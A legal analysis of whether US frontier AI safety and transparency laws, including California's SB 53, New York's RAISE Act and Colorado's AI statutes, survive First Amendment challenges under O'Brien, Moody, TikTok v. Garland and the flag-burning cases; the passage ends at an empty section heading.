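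Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that the company wants strict scrutiny, arguing that the law compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint. The company also argues that the law is too vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets. California and its supporters want the most lenient standard, rational basis review. One supporting brief, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has almost 30 co-signatories. The group's senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, expects the judges to favour California, but the article names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that a broad ruling for the company could endanger.

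The court could rule more narrowly. It could affirm Bernal solely because he did not misjudge an early record, and leave the choice of test for later. It could also rule against the state on vagueness or trade secrets, which would do less damage to other disclosure laws.

### How the publishing duties would fare

In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold still treated First Amendment challenges to SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a possibility. A court hearing one would have to extend *X.AI v. Bonta* to a different kind of information, which is easier for some parts of the transparency report than for others.

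The basic items should be safe. A model's release date, supported languages and intended uses are facts about a product, the kind Bernal thought customers were entitled to weigh. They also fit Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators should ask for facts rather than judgements, tie the disclosure to the product, and avoid imposing the government's framing of a contested issue.

Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are less secure on all three points. An assessment contains judgements, and the state defined the risk being assessed. The summaries are also less closely linked to a purchase, because few people choose a chatbot by its potential to help a stranger build a weapon. A hospital or bank buying access to a model might care more, especially about loss of control, and SB 53's findings mention protecting consumers. But the findings put more weight on informing the government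 and the public about dangers, which is more a public-safety purpose than a commercial one. If a court concluded that the summaries are not commercial speech, it would apply strict scrutiny.

California would then have little trouble showing a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show. Under the three laws, developers already send incident reports and internal-risk summaries confidentially to a state agency. A challenger would ask why the state needs to make developers publish their risk assessments when they could submit them the same way. The state would need to explain what publication adds, for example that outside researchers can find errors that a small agency would miss. General findings about the value of transparency and public trust would help less, given Bernal's warning about disclosure for its own sake.

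The confidential reports raise a milder version of the problem. A company that must tell an emergency agency about stolen model weights is compelled to communicate, but so is an employer that must report a workplace accident. The state isn't using the company to carry a message to anyone else. In *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, the state was also drawing companies into contested questions about other people's speech. An incident report that records a date, an event and a reason mostly avoids that difficulty.

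The ban on misleading statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. Misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection under *Central Hudson*, so the ban is easy to defend where a company describes its product to customers. It is harder to defend if an attorney general uses it against a chief executive's essay on whether AI will destroy civilisation, which is closer to political argument than to advertising. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should keep most such cases out of court.

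SB 53 and the RAISE Act both contain severability clauses, so a ruling against one duty need not invalidate the rest. The sentence that creates the framework duty uses separate verbs for writing, implementing, complying with and publishing the framework. A court that found the publishing requirement unconstitutional could strike that verb alone, and the attorney general could still penalise a company for violating its unpublished framework.

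## Establishing which governmental purpose a court will credit

After isolating a duty, a court must identify the governmental interest behind it. The state will almost always name an acceptable one, since few attorneys general would defend a statute by saying that the legislature disliked certain speech. The outcome therefore depends on when the court believes the state and what evidence it uses to check the state's claim.

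### Purpose and motive

A law's purpose is the interest it serves, which a court works out from the law's text, its operation and the public record. A legislator's motive is their private reason for supporting it. One senator might vote for a frontier AI law because she fears an engineered epidemic, and another because a chatbot's answers offended him, but the law's purpose is the same whichever of them cast the deciding vote.

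David O'Brien built much of his case on Congress's motive. *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*, an encyclopedia entry, says the legislative history made clear that the 1965 amendment was aimed at antiwar protest. But only three members had discussed the amendment's substance in debate, and Warren declined to void a statute over the remarks of "fewer than a handful" of legislators. He reasoned that what leads one member to make a speech may not be what leads hundreds of others to vote, and that Congress could pass the identical text again after a wiser speech. He gave more weight to the reports of the two armed services committees, which had worried about defiant card-burning because they thought it would disrupt the draft.

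Warren carelessly used both "purpose" and "motive" for what he refused to examine, although his own third condition requires a court to examine purpose. Two precedents that the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in the same part of the opinion clarify what he meant. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), it had struck down a Louisiana tax on advertising that fell only on newspapers with a large circulation, most of which opposed Senator Huey Long. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), it had allowed a challenge to an Alabama law that redrew Tuskegee's boundary to exclude nearly all the city's Black voters and none of its white ones. Warren read both as cases about a law's inevitable effect. A court may therefore infer a forbidden purpose from what a law does, but not from a few supporters' speeches alone.

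Two decades later, *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) concerned New York City's requirement that performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound equipment and technician. The organisers of an annual concert objected that this gave the city control over their music. Justice Kennedy wrote for the Court that the main question is whether the government adopted a rule because it disagreed with the message, and that the government's purpose is the "controlling consideration". The city wanted to keep noise away from nearby homes and a lawn set aside for quiet recreation, whatever the performers were singing.

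The city also wanted the concerts to sound good, which is closer to a judgement about music. The Court accepted that aim too, partly because the city's technicians in practice deferred to the organisers on the sound mix. It treated the way officials applied the rule as evidence of the rule's purpose.

A good purpose does not save every law under *Ward*. Since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law whose text sorts speech by subject gets strict scrutiny even if the government meant no harm. Purpose matters most when the text does not sort speech this way, because a suspect purpose can still subject a neutral-looking law to strict scrutiny.

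### Kagan's account of the doctrine

*O'Brien* and *Ward* seem to conflict. Under *O'Brien*, a court may not strike down a law because legislators had bad motives, yet under *Ward* it must ask whether the government acted out of disagreement with a message. Elena Kagan, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, offered a way to reconcile the cases in *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996). She argued that much of First Amendment doctrine is a means of detecting improper motives indirectly.

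She used "improper motives" chiefly to mean hostility to an idea as such and officials' wish to protect themselves from criticism. Judges have trouble proving either, for roughly the reasons Warren gave, so they rely on features of a law that tend to accompany bad motives. A ban on one subject is more likely than a ban on noise to come from hostility, because somebody had to choose the subject. Strict scrutiny then gives the government a chance to dispel the suspicion. A close fit between the law and a compelling interest makes the innocent explanation more believable, while a loose fit suggests that the stated interest is not the real one.

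Her account also explains why courts are lenient about incidental burdens. A general rule on conduct applies to many people who have nothing controversial to say, so it would be a poor way for a legislature to silence a critic. Courts have more reason for suspicion when the government's interest itself concerns expression, which is why such a law fails O'Brien's third condition and gets stricter review.

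Kagan's motive-based theory does not easily explain why courts sometimes strike down laws that nobody believes were malicious. When the Supreme Court invalidated Minnesota's newsprint and ink tax, it found no sign of a censorial motive apart from the structure of the tax itself. Kagan can answer that a structure which makes censorship easy is reason enough for suspicion. But readers can lose a newspaper whatever the legislature intended, and a theory based on motive gives that loss little independent weight. This matters for AI because a sincere safety rule might still remove a great deal of useful text.

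### Where courts look

Courts have never announced a fixed order for weighing evidence of a law's purpose, but some kinds of evidence are harder to overcome than others. Courts usually begin with the text and its exemptions, because the whole legislature voted on those words, and then look at how the law operates. Formal findings and committee reports can support or undermine what the text suggests. The state takes its litigation position last, and judges discount it if it looks like an afterthought, although an admission by the state can be decisive.

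*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) (*Turner I*) took this approach. Congress had required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. The operators argued that Congress preferred broadcasters' speech, and pointed to findings that praised local news and educational programming. Justice Kennedy acknowledged that even a law neutral on its face may be content-based if its "manifest purpose" is to regulate speech because of its message. He then looked at how the rules worked. They covered full-power stations regardless of what they broadcast, and an operator's burden depended on how many channels it had. Kennedy concluded that Congress wanted to preserve free television for the 40 percent of Americans without cable. He read the praise in the findings as showing only that Congress thought broadcasting worth saving.

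Four justices disagreed. Justice O'Connor thought that a preference for local programming, news and diversity of viewpoints was a preference about content, and that the findings plainly recorded it. Such findings are a risk for drafters, since with one more vote a few sentences of praise would have become a reason for strict scrutiny.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a legislature's findings did lead the Supreme Court to strike down its law. Pharmacies in Vermont kept records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies bought the data to tailor their sales visits. Vermont barred the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The state's lawyers said the law protected medical privacy. But the legislature had written that the goals of drug marketing often conflicted with the state's, and that the "marketplace for ideas" about medicines was one-sided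 because brand-name companies spent so much on promotion. The exemptions matched these findings, since researchers, insurers and others could still use the records, including to persuade doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs.

Kennedy, again writing for the majority, held that the law's express purpose and practical effect were to make one group's marketing less effective. He cited *O'Brien* for the point that a court may consider a statute's stated purposes as well as its inevitable effects. The privacy argument failed because a state worried about privacy would not have let almost everyone except marketers see the data. Under *O'Brien*, therefore, a court may count enacted findings against a law, but not individual legislators' remarks.

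### A state that named its own aim

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied O'Brien's third condition to a Texas law that prohibited the largest social media companies from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. Kagan, by then a justice, wrote the majority opinion. She did not need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because the law failed even the more lenient test.

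Texas openly sought to correct the mix of speech on the platforms, complaining in its briefs that the companies favoured certain viewpoints and that the balance was "skewed". Kagan found this interest very much related to the suppression of free expression, since a state may not change what private speakers convey in order to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. The state would have been changing the companies' own selection, even if Texas could describe its aim as adding speech because the platforms would have had to carry more of it.

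Kagan also quoted the politicians. The bill's sponsor had said that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservatives, and the governor had made a similar complaint when he signed it. Her opinion did not rest mainly on these remarks, so quoting them does not conflict with *O'Brien*, though it may seem to at first. The remarks matched the interest that the state's lawyers were asserting in court, so no judge had to guess whether the sponsor spoke for anyone else.

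The passage's weight as precedent is uncertain. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had incorrectly analysed the challenge to the whole statute, and Paradis describes the majority's holding on editorial judgment as at least a form of "guidance". But five justices joined the discussion of Texas's interest, so lower courts are likely to follow it.

Kagan added that many possible interests relating to social media could satisfy the third condition. Preventing an epidemic is a much easier interest to defend than correcting political balance, so a state can cite *Moody* in defense of a frontier AI law with little risk.

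### Laws with more than one aim

Legislatures often pass laws for several purposes, and there is little case law on mixed purposes. *O'Brien*'s phrase "in some measure" suggests that one suspect purpose is enough to invalidate a law. The Court was more forgiving in *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), which concerned where adult cinemas could open. It rejected the federal appeals court's view that the ordinance was invalid if a wish to restrict speech was "a motivating factor". The trial judge had found that the city's "predominate" concern was the cinemas' effect on their surroundings, and the Supreme Court considered that enough to make the city's interest unrelated to the suppression of free expression.

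The most important recent decision is *TikTok v. Garland*, from January 2025. Congress had passed a statute imposing prohibitions on TikTok from 19 January because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. The platform could avoid them through a "qualified divestiture", meaning a sale that the President determined would end its control by a foreign adversary (Supreme Court, 2025). The government defended the law on the grounds that China could obtain sensitive data about American users and that it could covertly manipulate what they saw.

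The data aim is unrelated to expression. The manipulation aim is harder to classify, because the government feared how certain videos would influence viewers, and a foreign owner's choice of videos looks much like the editorial judgment that *Moody* protected. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had avoided classifying the two aims by upholding the law under strict scrutiny and accepting both as compelling.

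The Supreme Court reached the same result on narrower grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the justices thought it "not clear" whether the statute regulated expression directly, so they assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They then classified the law as content-neutral. Dorsey's *The Supreme Court of the United States issued one decision today*, a law firm's summary, explains that the prohibitions depended on a foreign adversary's control and that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was a content-neutral justification. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

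TikTok argued that the aim of preventing manipulation tainted the whole law. It said the government had claimed only at the last stage that data protection alone was sufficient, and could not prove that Congress would have acted on that basis. The justices replied that nobody had cited a case fixing the level of scrutiny for a federal statute with one neutral justification and one based on content. They declined to set a rule and instead applied the test the challengers proposed, asking whether Congress would have passed the same provisions to protect data alone. The House committee's report focused overwhelmingly on data, and the justices found no sign that any legislator had disputed the danger. They concluded that Congress would have passed the provisions for that reason alone, so they did not have to decide whether the aim of preventing manipulation was legitimate.

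Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed that second aim. One man's "covert content manipulation", he wrote, is another's "editorial discretion". He also had serious reservations about whether the law was content-neutral.

A state defending a mixed-purpose AI law can use this approach only if it has a record like the one Congress had. It needs documents from before the lawsuit showing that the legislature would have passed the same provision for the neutral purpose alone. Courts may also defer less to the state, because the justices were deferring to Congress on national security and stressed that their ruling was narrow.

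The counterfactual test cannot help with the pathogen rule, which may have only one aim. A court cannot separate a legitimate purpose from a suspect one in that rule, so the difficulty is how the harm comes about.

### The record behind the frontier AI laws

On this evidence, the enacted frontier laws are in a strong position. Their definitions of catastrophic risk leave out political bias and misinformation, which a legislature trying to steer political opinion would probably have included.

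The findings of SB 53 support its text. California's legislature wrote that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It cited an expert report on frontier AI policy that Governor Newsom had commissioned. It also listed the broader and vaguer aims of accountability, competition and public trust. None of the findings disparages a viewpoint the way Vermont's findings disparaged drug marketing.

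A challenger might point to the legislature's wish to alert the public to the risks of advanced models. That aim does concern what people hear, and after *Moody* a state cannot defend it merely by saying that it adds information. But Texas wanted to change what the platforms chose to carry, while California asks a developer to describe its own tests and precautions. The state's interest in informing people matters to the compelled speech argument, where it may prove too weak, but it does not show that the state wanted to suppress anything.

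Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 is ambiguous evidence of the state's purpose. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which suggests that even an opponent understood the bill as a safety measure. But he also complained that it lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing, and a challenger could use that complaint to attack the evidence for any successor. He mentioned misinformation and deepfakes as risks that other bills addressed that year. The passage would be weak evidence of SB 53's purpose, because it described different legislation and came from a governor who was rejecting SB 1047.

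The state's actions after the veto are better evidence. The state commissioned the expert report, and the legislature then passed a narrower law that relied on it. The government appears to have been responding to criticism of its evidence, which would reassure a court that shared Kagan's view of the doctrine.

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act gave challengers little evidence of a purpose to suppress expression. When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, accused "big tech oligarchs" of putting profits ahead of safety. The Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, spoke of protecting Americans from the worst of AI's harms. Gounardes's phrase sounds like the Texas sponsor's in *Moody*, but he was objecting to the companies' carelessness, while the Texas sponsor objected to which opinions the companies were removing. Gounardes expressed hostility to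 an industry, which is common in regulation, rather than to an idea.

Under *O'Brien*, a few careless remarks about chatbots and politics would not have invalidated the act anyway, but they would matter if New York's lawyers adopted the same aim in court. Judges are also slow to hold a state responsible for what its allies say. The Volokh Conspiracy records that the judge in *X.AI v. Bonta* would not attribute a labour federation's argument to California. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit panel hearing xAI's appeal seemed sceptical of the company's case in November 2026.

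The analysis would change if a legislature added an aim about bias, ideology or misinformation. If a state required each safety framework to cover an eleventh topic, how the developer prevents its models from spreading political misinformation, the state's interest in that topic would be the quality of public debate. Under *Moody*, a state's interest in improving public debate by changing private speech is related to the suppression of expression, so the state would have to defend the topic under strict scrutiny.

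Whether adding misinformation would damage the rest of the statute depends on where the drafters put it. If it were a separate topic on a list, a court could strike it and leave the other ten. The state could also argue, following *TikTok*, that the legislature would have passed the other provisions without it, citing California and Illinois, which did. If the drafters instead put misinformation into the definition of catastrophic risk, the new aim would affect every duty that uses the definition, including testing, mitigation and incident reporting. A court would then find it much harder to separate the neutral and suspect aims.

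### xAI's suit against Colorado

The clearest real example of an AI law open to this attack was Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. This is a different kind of law from SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) groups together as laws on frontier model safety. Still, the lawsuit against it is a useful guide to the arguments a frontier developer would make about purpose.

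xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, starts from the definition. The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. It then exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI calls this viewpoint discrimination. In its view Colorado was not against disparate results in general, only against those it considered the wrong kind, and the law "blesses the very thing it supposedly condemns".

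xAI also points out that the act contained no statement of purpose and no findings showing that the discrimination it addressed was occurring. It says that to avoid liability it would have to change Grok's training data, its fine-tuning or the instructions that govern its answers, which would put Colorado's idea of fairness into the model. The complaint quotes *Moody* on the danger of a government altering private speech to reach "its own conception of speech nirvana".

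This argument is partly persuasive, and its strongest point is the exemption. Without findings, the state had no enacted explanation for why it considered one kind of differential treatment harmful and another harmless. It could have offered one in court, but a judge would have had to rely on its lawyers' claim that this was the original reason.

The viewpoint discrimination claim is still weaker than it sounds. The exemption covered using AI to expand a pool of applicants, not expressing an opinion about diversity. Grok could have argued that diversity programmes are unjust without bringing xAI within the definition, provided that nobody's job or loan depended on the answer. Laws against discrimination in hiring have always applied to decisions that people make and communicate in words. A court could have credited Colorado with an ordinary interest in fair decisions and then asked whether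 the duty burdened more expression than necessary.

xAI uses officials' remarks too. Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations", partly because it regulated results regardless of intent, and Attorney General Weiser later called it "really problematic". These quotations are embarrassing, but they do not show a forbidden purpose. Polis was worried about innovation and a patchwork of state rules, and neither man said that he wanted to change anyone's opinions. Such remarks can support an argument that the law was badly tailored.

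On 24 April the Justice Department intervened against the law on different grounds, arguing that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon, who said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the intervention as the administration's first move in court to limit the states' power over AI. The complaint that a state is imposing an ideology can also be used against the administration, because *Moody* would be just as much of an obstacle to a federal law ordering private developers to remove ideas the administration considers "woke".

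No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement at the request of all the parties, who expected the legislature to amend or replace the law. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 26-189, signed on 14 May, repealed the 2024 act before it took effect. The new statute drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It focuses on telling people when an automated system influences an important decision about them and letting them correct errors and request a human review. Its main requirements apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

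The suit nevertheless survives, because Chung's order also covers replacement legislation. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the state's final rules to seek an injunction, and the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Colorado adopted the rules in the second half of November 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which puts xAI's deadline in December. The firm cautions that xAI might not file.

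If it does, it will need a different argument about purpose. The duty at the centre of its original complaint is gone, and developers' remaining obligations are mostly to disclose what a system is for and where it falls short. The state has also begun to fill the gap in its record with a statement of basis, authority and purpose, which the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) published with its proposed rules. The statement is less authoritative than legislative findings because it explains the rules rather than why legislators voted as they did, but it predates the court's ruling.

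Sequeira (2026) reported in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that a new federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination.

### Signs of a pretext

A court that doubts a state's account looks for a mismatch between the stated aim and the law. Exemptions are the most telling, since they show what the legislature was willing to tolerate. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a Missouri suburb had banned most signs at private homes to prevent visual clutter, and used the ban against a woman with a small antiwar sign in her window. The Supreme Court observed that exemptions can make the government's reason for restricting speech less credible, and in *Sorrell* they nearly disproved the state's reason.

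The exclusions in the frontier laws pass this test fairly well. The exclusion for information already public fits the stated aim, and the one for lawful federal activity has an obvious innocent explanation, because states have little power to regulate the federal government. A court would be suspicious of an exemption that depended on opinion or affiliation, such as one for models that a state agency had certified as politically balanced.

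Thin evidence of harm can also lead a court to doubt the stated purpose. In *Turner I*, Kennedy wrote for four justices that the government must show that the harms it recites are "real, not merely conjectural", and the Court sent the case back to the trial court for a fuller record. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the flag-burning case, the Court dismissed the state's interest in preventing breaches of the peace because no disturbance had occurred. Frontier AI laws are vulnerable on this point because, when California legislated, no model had caused a catastrophe on the scale its statute addresses. But *Turner I* also allows legislatures to make reasonable predictions, and it would be unfair to require a state to wait for a catastrophe before acting. Large developers are also poorly placed to call the danger a pretext, since they had already published frameworks for managing it.

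Opponents of these laws are most likely to point to selective coverage as a sign that the stated purpose is not the real one. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that an early version of the California bill held makers of new frontier models to stricter standards than companies working with derivative models. The enacted laws draw a similar line by revenue, so a smaller company with an equally capable model escapes the heaviest duties. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state left other violent entertainment alone. The Court warned that such gaps raise doubts about whether the government is really pursuing the interest it invokes.

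But selectivity doesn't always indicate hostility. The justices allowed Congress to single out TikTok by name because its ownership and the amount of data it held set it apart, and courts regularly let legislatures address the most pressing part of a problem first. Selection looks most suspect when it follows viewpoint, as Louisiana's newspaper tax did. A revenue threshold is a poor way to target a viewpoint. In its Colorado complaint, xAI describes the leading laboratories as having "starkly divergent philosophies" and presents Grok as an alternative to rivals with progressive ideals. A law that covers companies on both sides of that divide is unlikely to be a disguised attack on either.

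A valid statute could still be enforced for an improper purpose. Warren's reluctance to examine motive concerned legislatures, whose members vote for many reasons. Courts are more willing to examine motive when a single attorney general decides whom to sue. A developer could claim retaliation if it had proof that an official pursued it over its incident reports because of its chatbot's politics and overlooked the same failings at a competitor.

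## Asking whether the harm comes from what the output communicates

A court may accept a state's stated purpose and still hold that its law fails O'Brien's third condition. A legislature that barred models from giving instructions for making a pathogen would clearly want to prevent deaths. But those deaths would result from what someone learned from a model's output, and the Supreme Court has treated some harms of that kind as inseparable from expression. It uses the term "communicative impact" for the effect that speech has on a recipient's mind through its meaning. The Court developed the idea in cases about flag burning, embassy protests and adult cinemas, and not all of it transfers easily to a machine that answers questions.

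### The flag-burning case

During the 1984 Republican National Convention in Dallas, about 100 people marched through the city to protest against the Reagan administration. One of them took an American flag from a pole outside a building and gave it to Gregory Lee Johnson, who soaked it in kerosene and burned it in front of City Hall. Nobody was injured, but several witnesses testified that the burning had seriously offended them. Prosecutors charged only Johnson, under a Texas law against desecrating venerated objects, and he received a year in prison and a $2,000 fine.

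Texas's highest criminal court threw out the conviction, and in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion (available in WashU's edited text) sets out steps that a judge could follow for an AI law. A court first asks whether the conduct was expressive enough to involve the First Amendment, which Texas conceded. It then decides whether the state's interest is related to suppressing expression. If it isn't, O'Brien's test applies; if it is, the state must meet a stricter standard. Brennan also allowed for cases in which the facts don't involve the state's interest, which then "drops out of the picture".

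Texas said it wanted to prevent breaches of the peace, but the Court found that this interest was not at stake. The state admitted that no breach had occurred during the flag burning or in response to it, and its only evidence of public reaction came from witnesses who were offended. Brennan wrote that a state may not presume that people who take offence will turn violent. Under *Brandenburg*, a court has to look at the actual circumstances. Texas also already had a separate statute against disturbing the peace.

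A footnote to this passage may matter more for AI than the holding. Johnson had argued that even the interest in keeping the peace was related to expression, because any violence would have been a reaction to his message. Brennan replied that this might read too much into the Court's earlier decisions. He suggested that preventing a violent reaction may not be related to expression in the same way as preventing offence. He left the point undecided because no violence had occurred or threatened to occur. The pathogen rule raises a similar problem, because the state fears physical harm caused by somebody's response to words.

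Texas also wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol of nationhood and national unity. Brennan held that this interest was related to expression. The state feared that people who saw a flag burn would think that the flag stood for something less admirable, or that the nation was not united. He wrote that these worries "blossom only when a person's treatment of the flag communicates some message". O'Brien's test therefore did not apply.

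To decide how strict the review should be, Brennan looked at what the statute covered, which was only mistreatment that a person knew would seriously offend onlookers. A man who burned a worn-out flag to dispose of it respectfully committed no crime, and federal law recommends burning for that purpose. Whether Johnson had broken the law therefore depended on the "likely communicative impact" of what he did. Texas argued that the test was what the burner knew, not how onlookers reacted. Brennan called this distinction "too precious", since either version would protect onlookers from being offended by an idea. He applied the most exacting scrutiny, and the conviction failed it because a government may not prohibit the expression of an idea merely because the idea is offensive.

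Brennan did not doubt that Texas had a legitimate interest in encouraging respect for the flag, but the Court objected to the means the state had chosen. An interest can therefore be legitimate and still fail O'Brien's third condition, so stressing how many lives an AI law might save does little to help a state meet that condition. That number helps show that the interest is substantial, as O'Brien's second condition requires, or compelling, if the court applies strict scrutiny.

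The Court also made clear that flag-burners are not immune from ordinary law. Texas had not prosecuted Johnson for theft, trespass or arson, and Brennan warned against reading the decision as permission to steal a flag to burn it. Stealing a flag harms its owner whatever the thief meant to express, and the same is true of stealing model weights.

Chief Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that Texas had punished Johnson for using one particular symbol and not for his idea, which he could have expressed in many other ways. Johnson had denounced the country aloud during the march without being arrested for it. A state could make a similar argument from the statutory exclusion for information that the public can already find elsewhere, since users remain free to read that information. But under Brennan's majority opinion, a law justified by a message's effect is not valid just because the speaker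 has other ways to express the message.

### A neutral statute and Ely's test

Congress tried to solve the problem by redrafting, leaving any mention of offence out of the Flag Protection Act of 1989 and hoping that courts would consider it neutral, according to MTSU's *United States v. Eichman*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of the First Amendment. The act punished anyone who knowingly mutilated, defaced, physically defiled, burned or trampled on an American flag, or kept one on the floor or ground. It exempted the disposal of worn or soiled flags. When protesters burned flags on the steps of the Capitol and in Seattle, the government argued that it was protecting the physical flag in all circumstances, regardless of anyone's message or its effect on a crowd.

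In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Eichman* (1990), Brennan and the same four colleagues rejected that argument. He reasoned that the government's only reason for protecting the physical condition of privately owned flags was to preserve a symbol, and that damaging one flag doesn't affect the symbol unless somebody sees the damage and draws a conclusion from it. Secretly destroying a flag in one's own basement, he wrote, would not threaten what the flag means.

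The example shows how the flag cases differ from *O'Brien*, where the government lost a usable draft card whether or not anyone watched it burn.

Brennan found confirmation in the wording of the 1989 act, whose verbs, apart from "burns", describe disrespect. The act did not prohibit flying a flag in a storm, which can also damage it, because nobody takes that as an insult. A frontier AI statute could run into the same difficulty if its drafters tried to avoid the First Amendment by banning the release of any "hazardous" model without mentioning text, answers or information. A judge following *Eichman* would still ask what makes a particular model hazardous, and some are hazardous because of what they would tell people.

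The legal scholar John Hart Ely had proposed a general version of this inquiry in a 1975 article on flag desecration. Ely thought it pointless to sort acts into speech and conduct, because burning a draft card in protest is entirely both. He would have courts ask whether the harm the state wants to avert arises from the fact that the defendant is communicating, and more particularly from how people can be expected to react to the message, or whether it would arise even if the act communicated nothing. A tarnished symbol is a harm of the first kind, and a lost draft card is a harm of the second.

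In flag cases, the two halves of Ely's first question have the same answer, because the harm depends on communication and consists of how people react to a message. With instructions, the answers can differ. Someone who follows a recipe for a nerve agent depends entirely on what it communicates, but he only has to learn from it, not be persuaded, angered or moved by it. When a court applies Ely's test to an AI model that gives dangerous advice, the main point in dispute is whether learning counts as a reaction to a message.

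Justice Brennan's example of a flag secretly destroyed in a basement can be adapted to AI. Suppose a model writes a complete protocol for making a pathogen, and a routine process deletes the file before anyone opens it. The public is no worse off. But an AI agent that shut down a hospital's network would endanger patients even if no one read its commands.

### Secondary effects and their limit

A state might concede that its rule refers to content and still argue that the harm is a secondary effect, meaning one that accompanies speech but does not arise from its communicative impact. The argument comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986), which concerned a city ordinance that kept adult cinemas at least 1,000 feet from homes, churches, parks and schools. Renton had no such cinemas when its mayor suggested in 1980 that the council consider regulating them.

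Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, treated the ordinance as content-neutral, although it looked content-based because an official had to know what a cinema showed to apply it. He held that the city was aiming to prevent crime and protect shops and property values in the surrounding streets, so it could justify the ordinance "without reference to the content of the regulated speech". He borrowed a point from Justice Powell's concurring opinion in a similar case from Detroit, that a city that disliked the films' message would have tried to close the cinemas or limit their number instead of restricting where they could operate.

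Two years later, in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this reasoning to a District of Columbia law that banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy if they tended to bring its government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". The District argued that international law required it to shield diplomats from affronts to their dignity, and it called this concern a secondary effect. Justice O'Connor read *Renton* to mean that secondary effects happen to be associated with a type of speech but have nothing to do with its content, whereas a diplomat insulted by a sign is reacting to its content. MTSU's *Boos v. Barry* summarises her point as a rule about "listeners' reactions to speech".

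Only Justices Stevens and Scalia joined O'Connor on this point, but Brennan and Marshall reached the same conclusion about listeners. They would also have confined *Renton* to businesses that sell sexually explicit material. Brennan thought that any restriction whose application depends on content is content-based, whatever its aim, and that a rule based on aims would be dangerously uncertain. The majority in *Johnson* adopted the rule about listeners' reactions the following year, so it is settled law.

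The Court struck down the ban on signs but upheld another clause of the same District of Columbia law, which let police disperse crowds near embassies. The appeals court had interpreted that clause to apply only when officers reasonably believed that a gathering threatened an embassy's security or peace. A crowd that blocks an embassy's door is a problem regardless of the message on its signs. The decision is a useful precedent for a frontier AI statute that covers both dangerous advice and autonomous attacks, because a court can uphold the provision on attacks without accepting the one on advice.

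The Court applied the same limit in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Massachusetts had created a 35-foot buffer zone around the entrances of abortion clinics, and in practice it mostly excluded opponents of abortion. The Court still considered the law content-neutral because, as MTSU's *McCullen v. Coakley* recounts, legislators were responding to crowding, obstruction and violence. Chief Justice Roberts added that the law would not have been neutral if the state had been concerned with "undesirable effects" arising from the direct impact of speech on its audience. Patients' discomfort alone would not have given the state a neutral reason to restrict the protesters.

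Massachusetts still lost, because the buffer zone made it much harder to hold quiet conversations with women approaching a clinic, and the Court found that the state had burdened more speech than it needed to. A state whose AI law satisfies O'Brien's third condition could lose in the same way on the fourth.

### Outputs that persuade or offend

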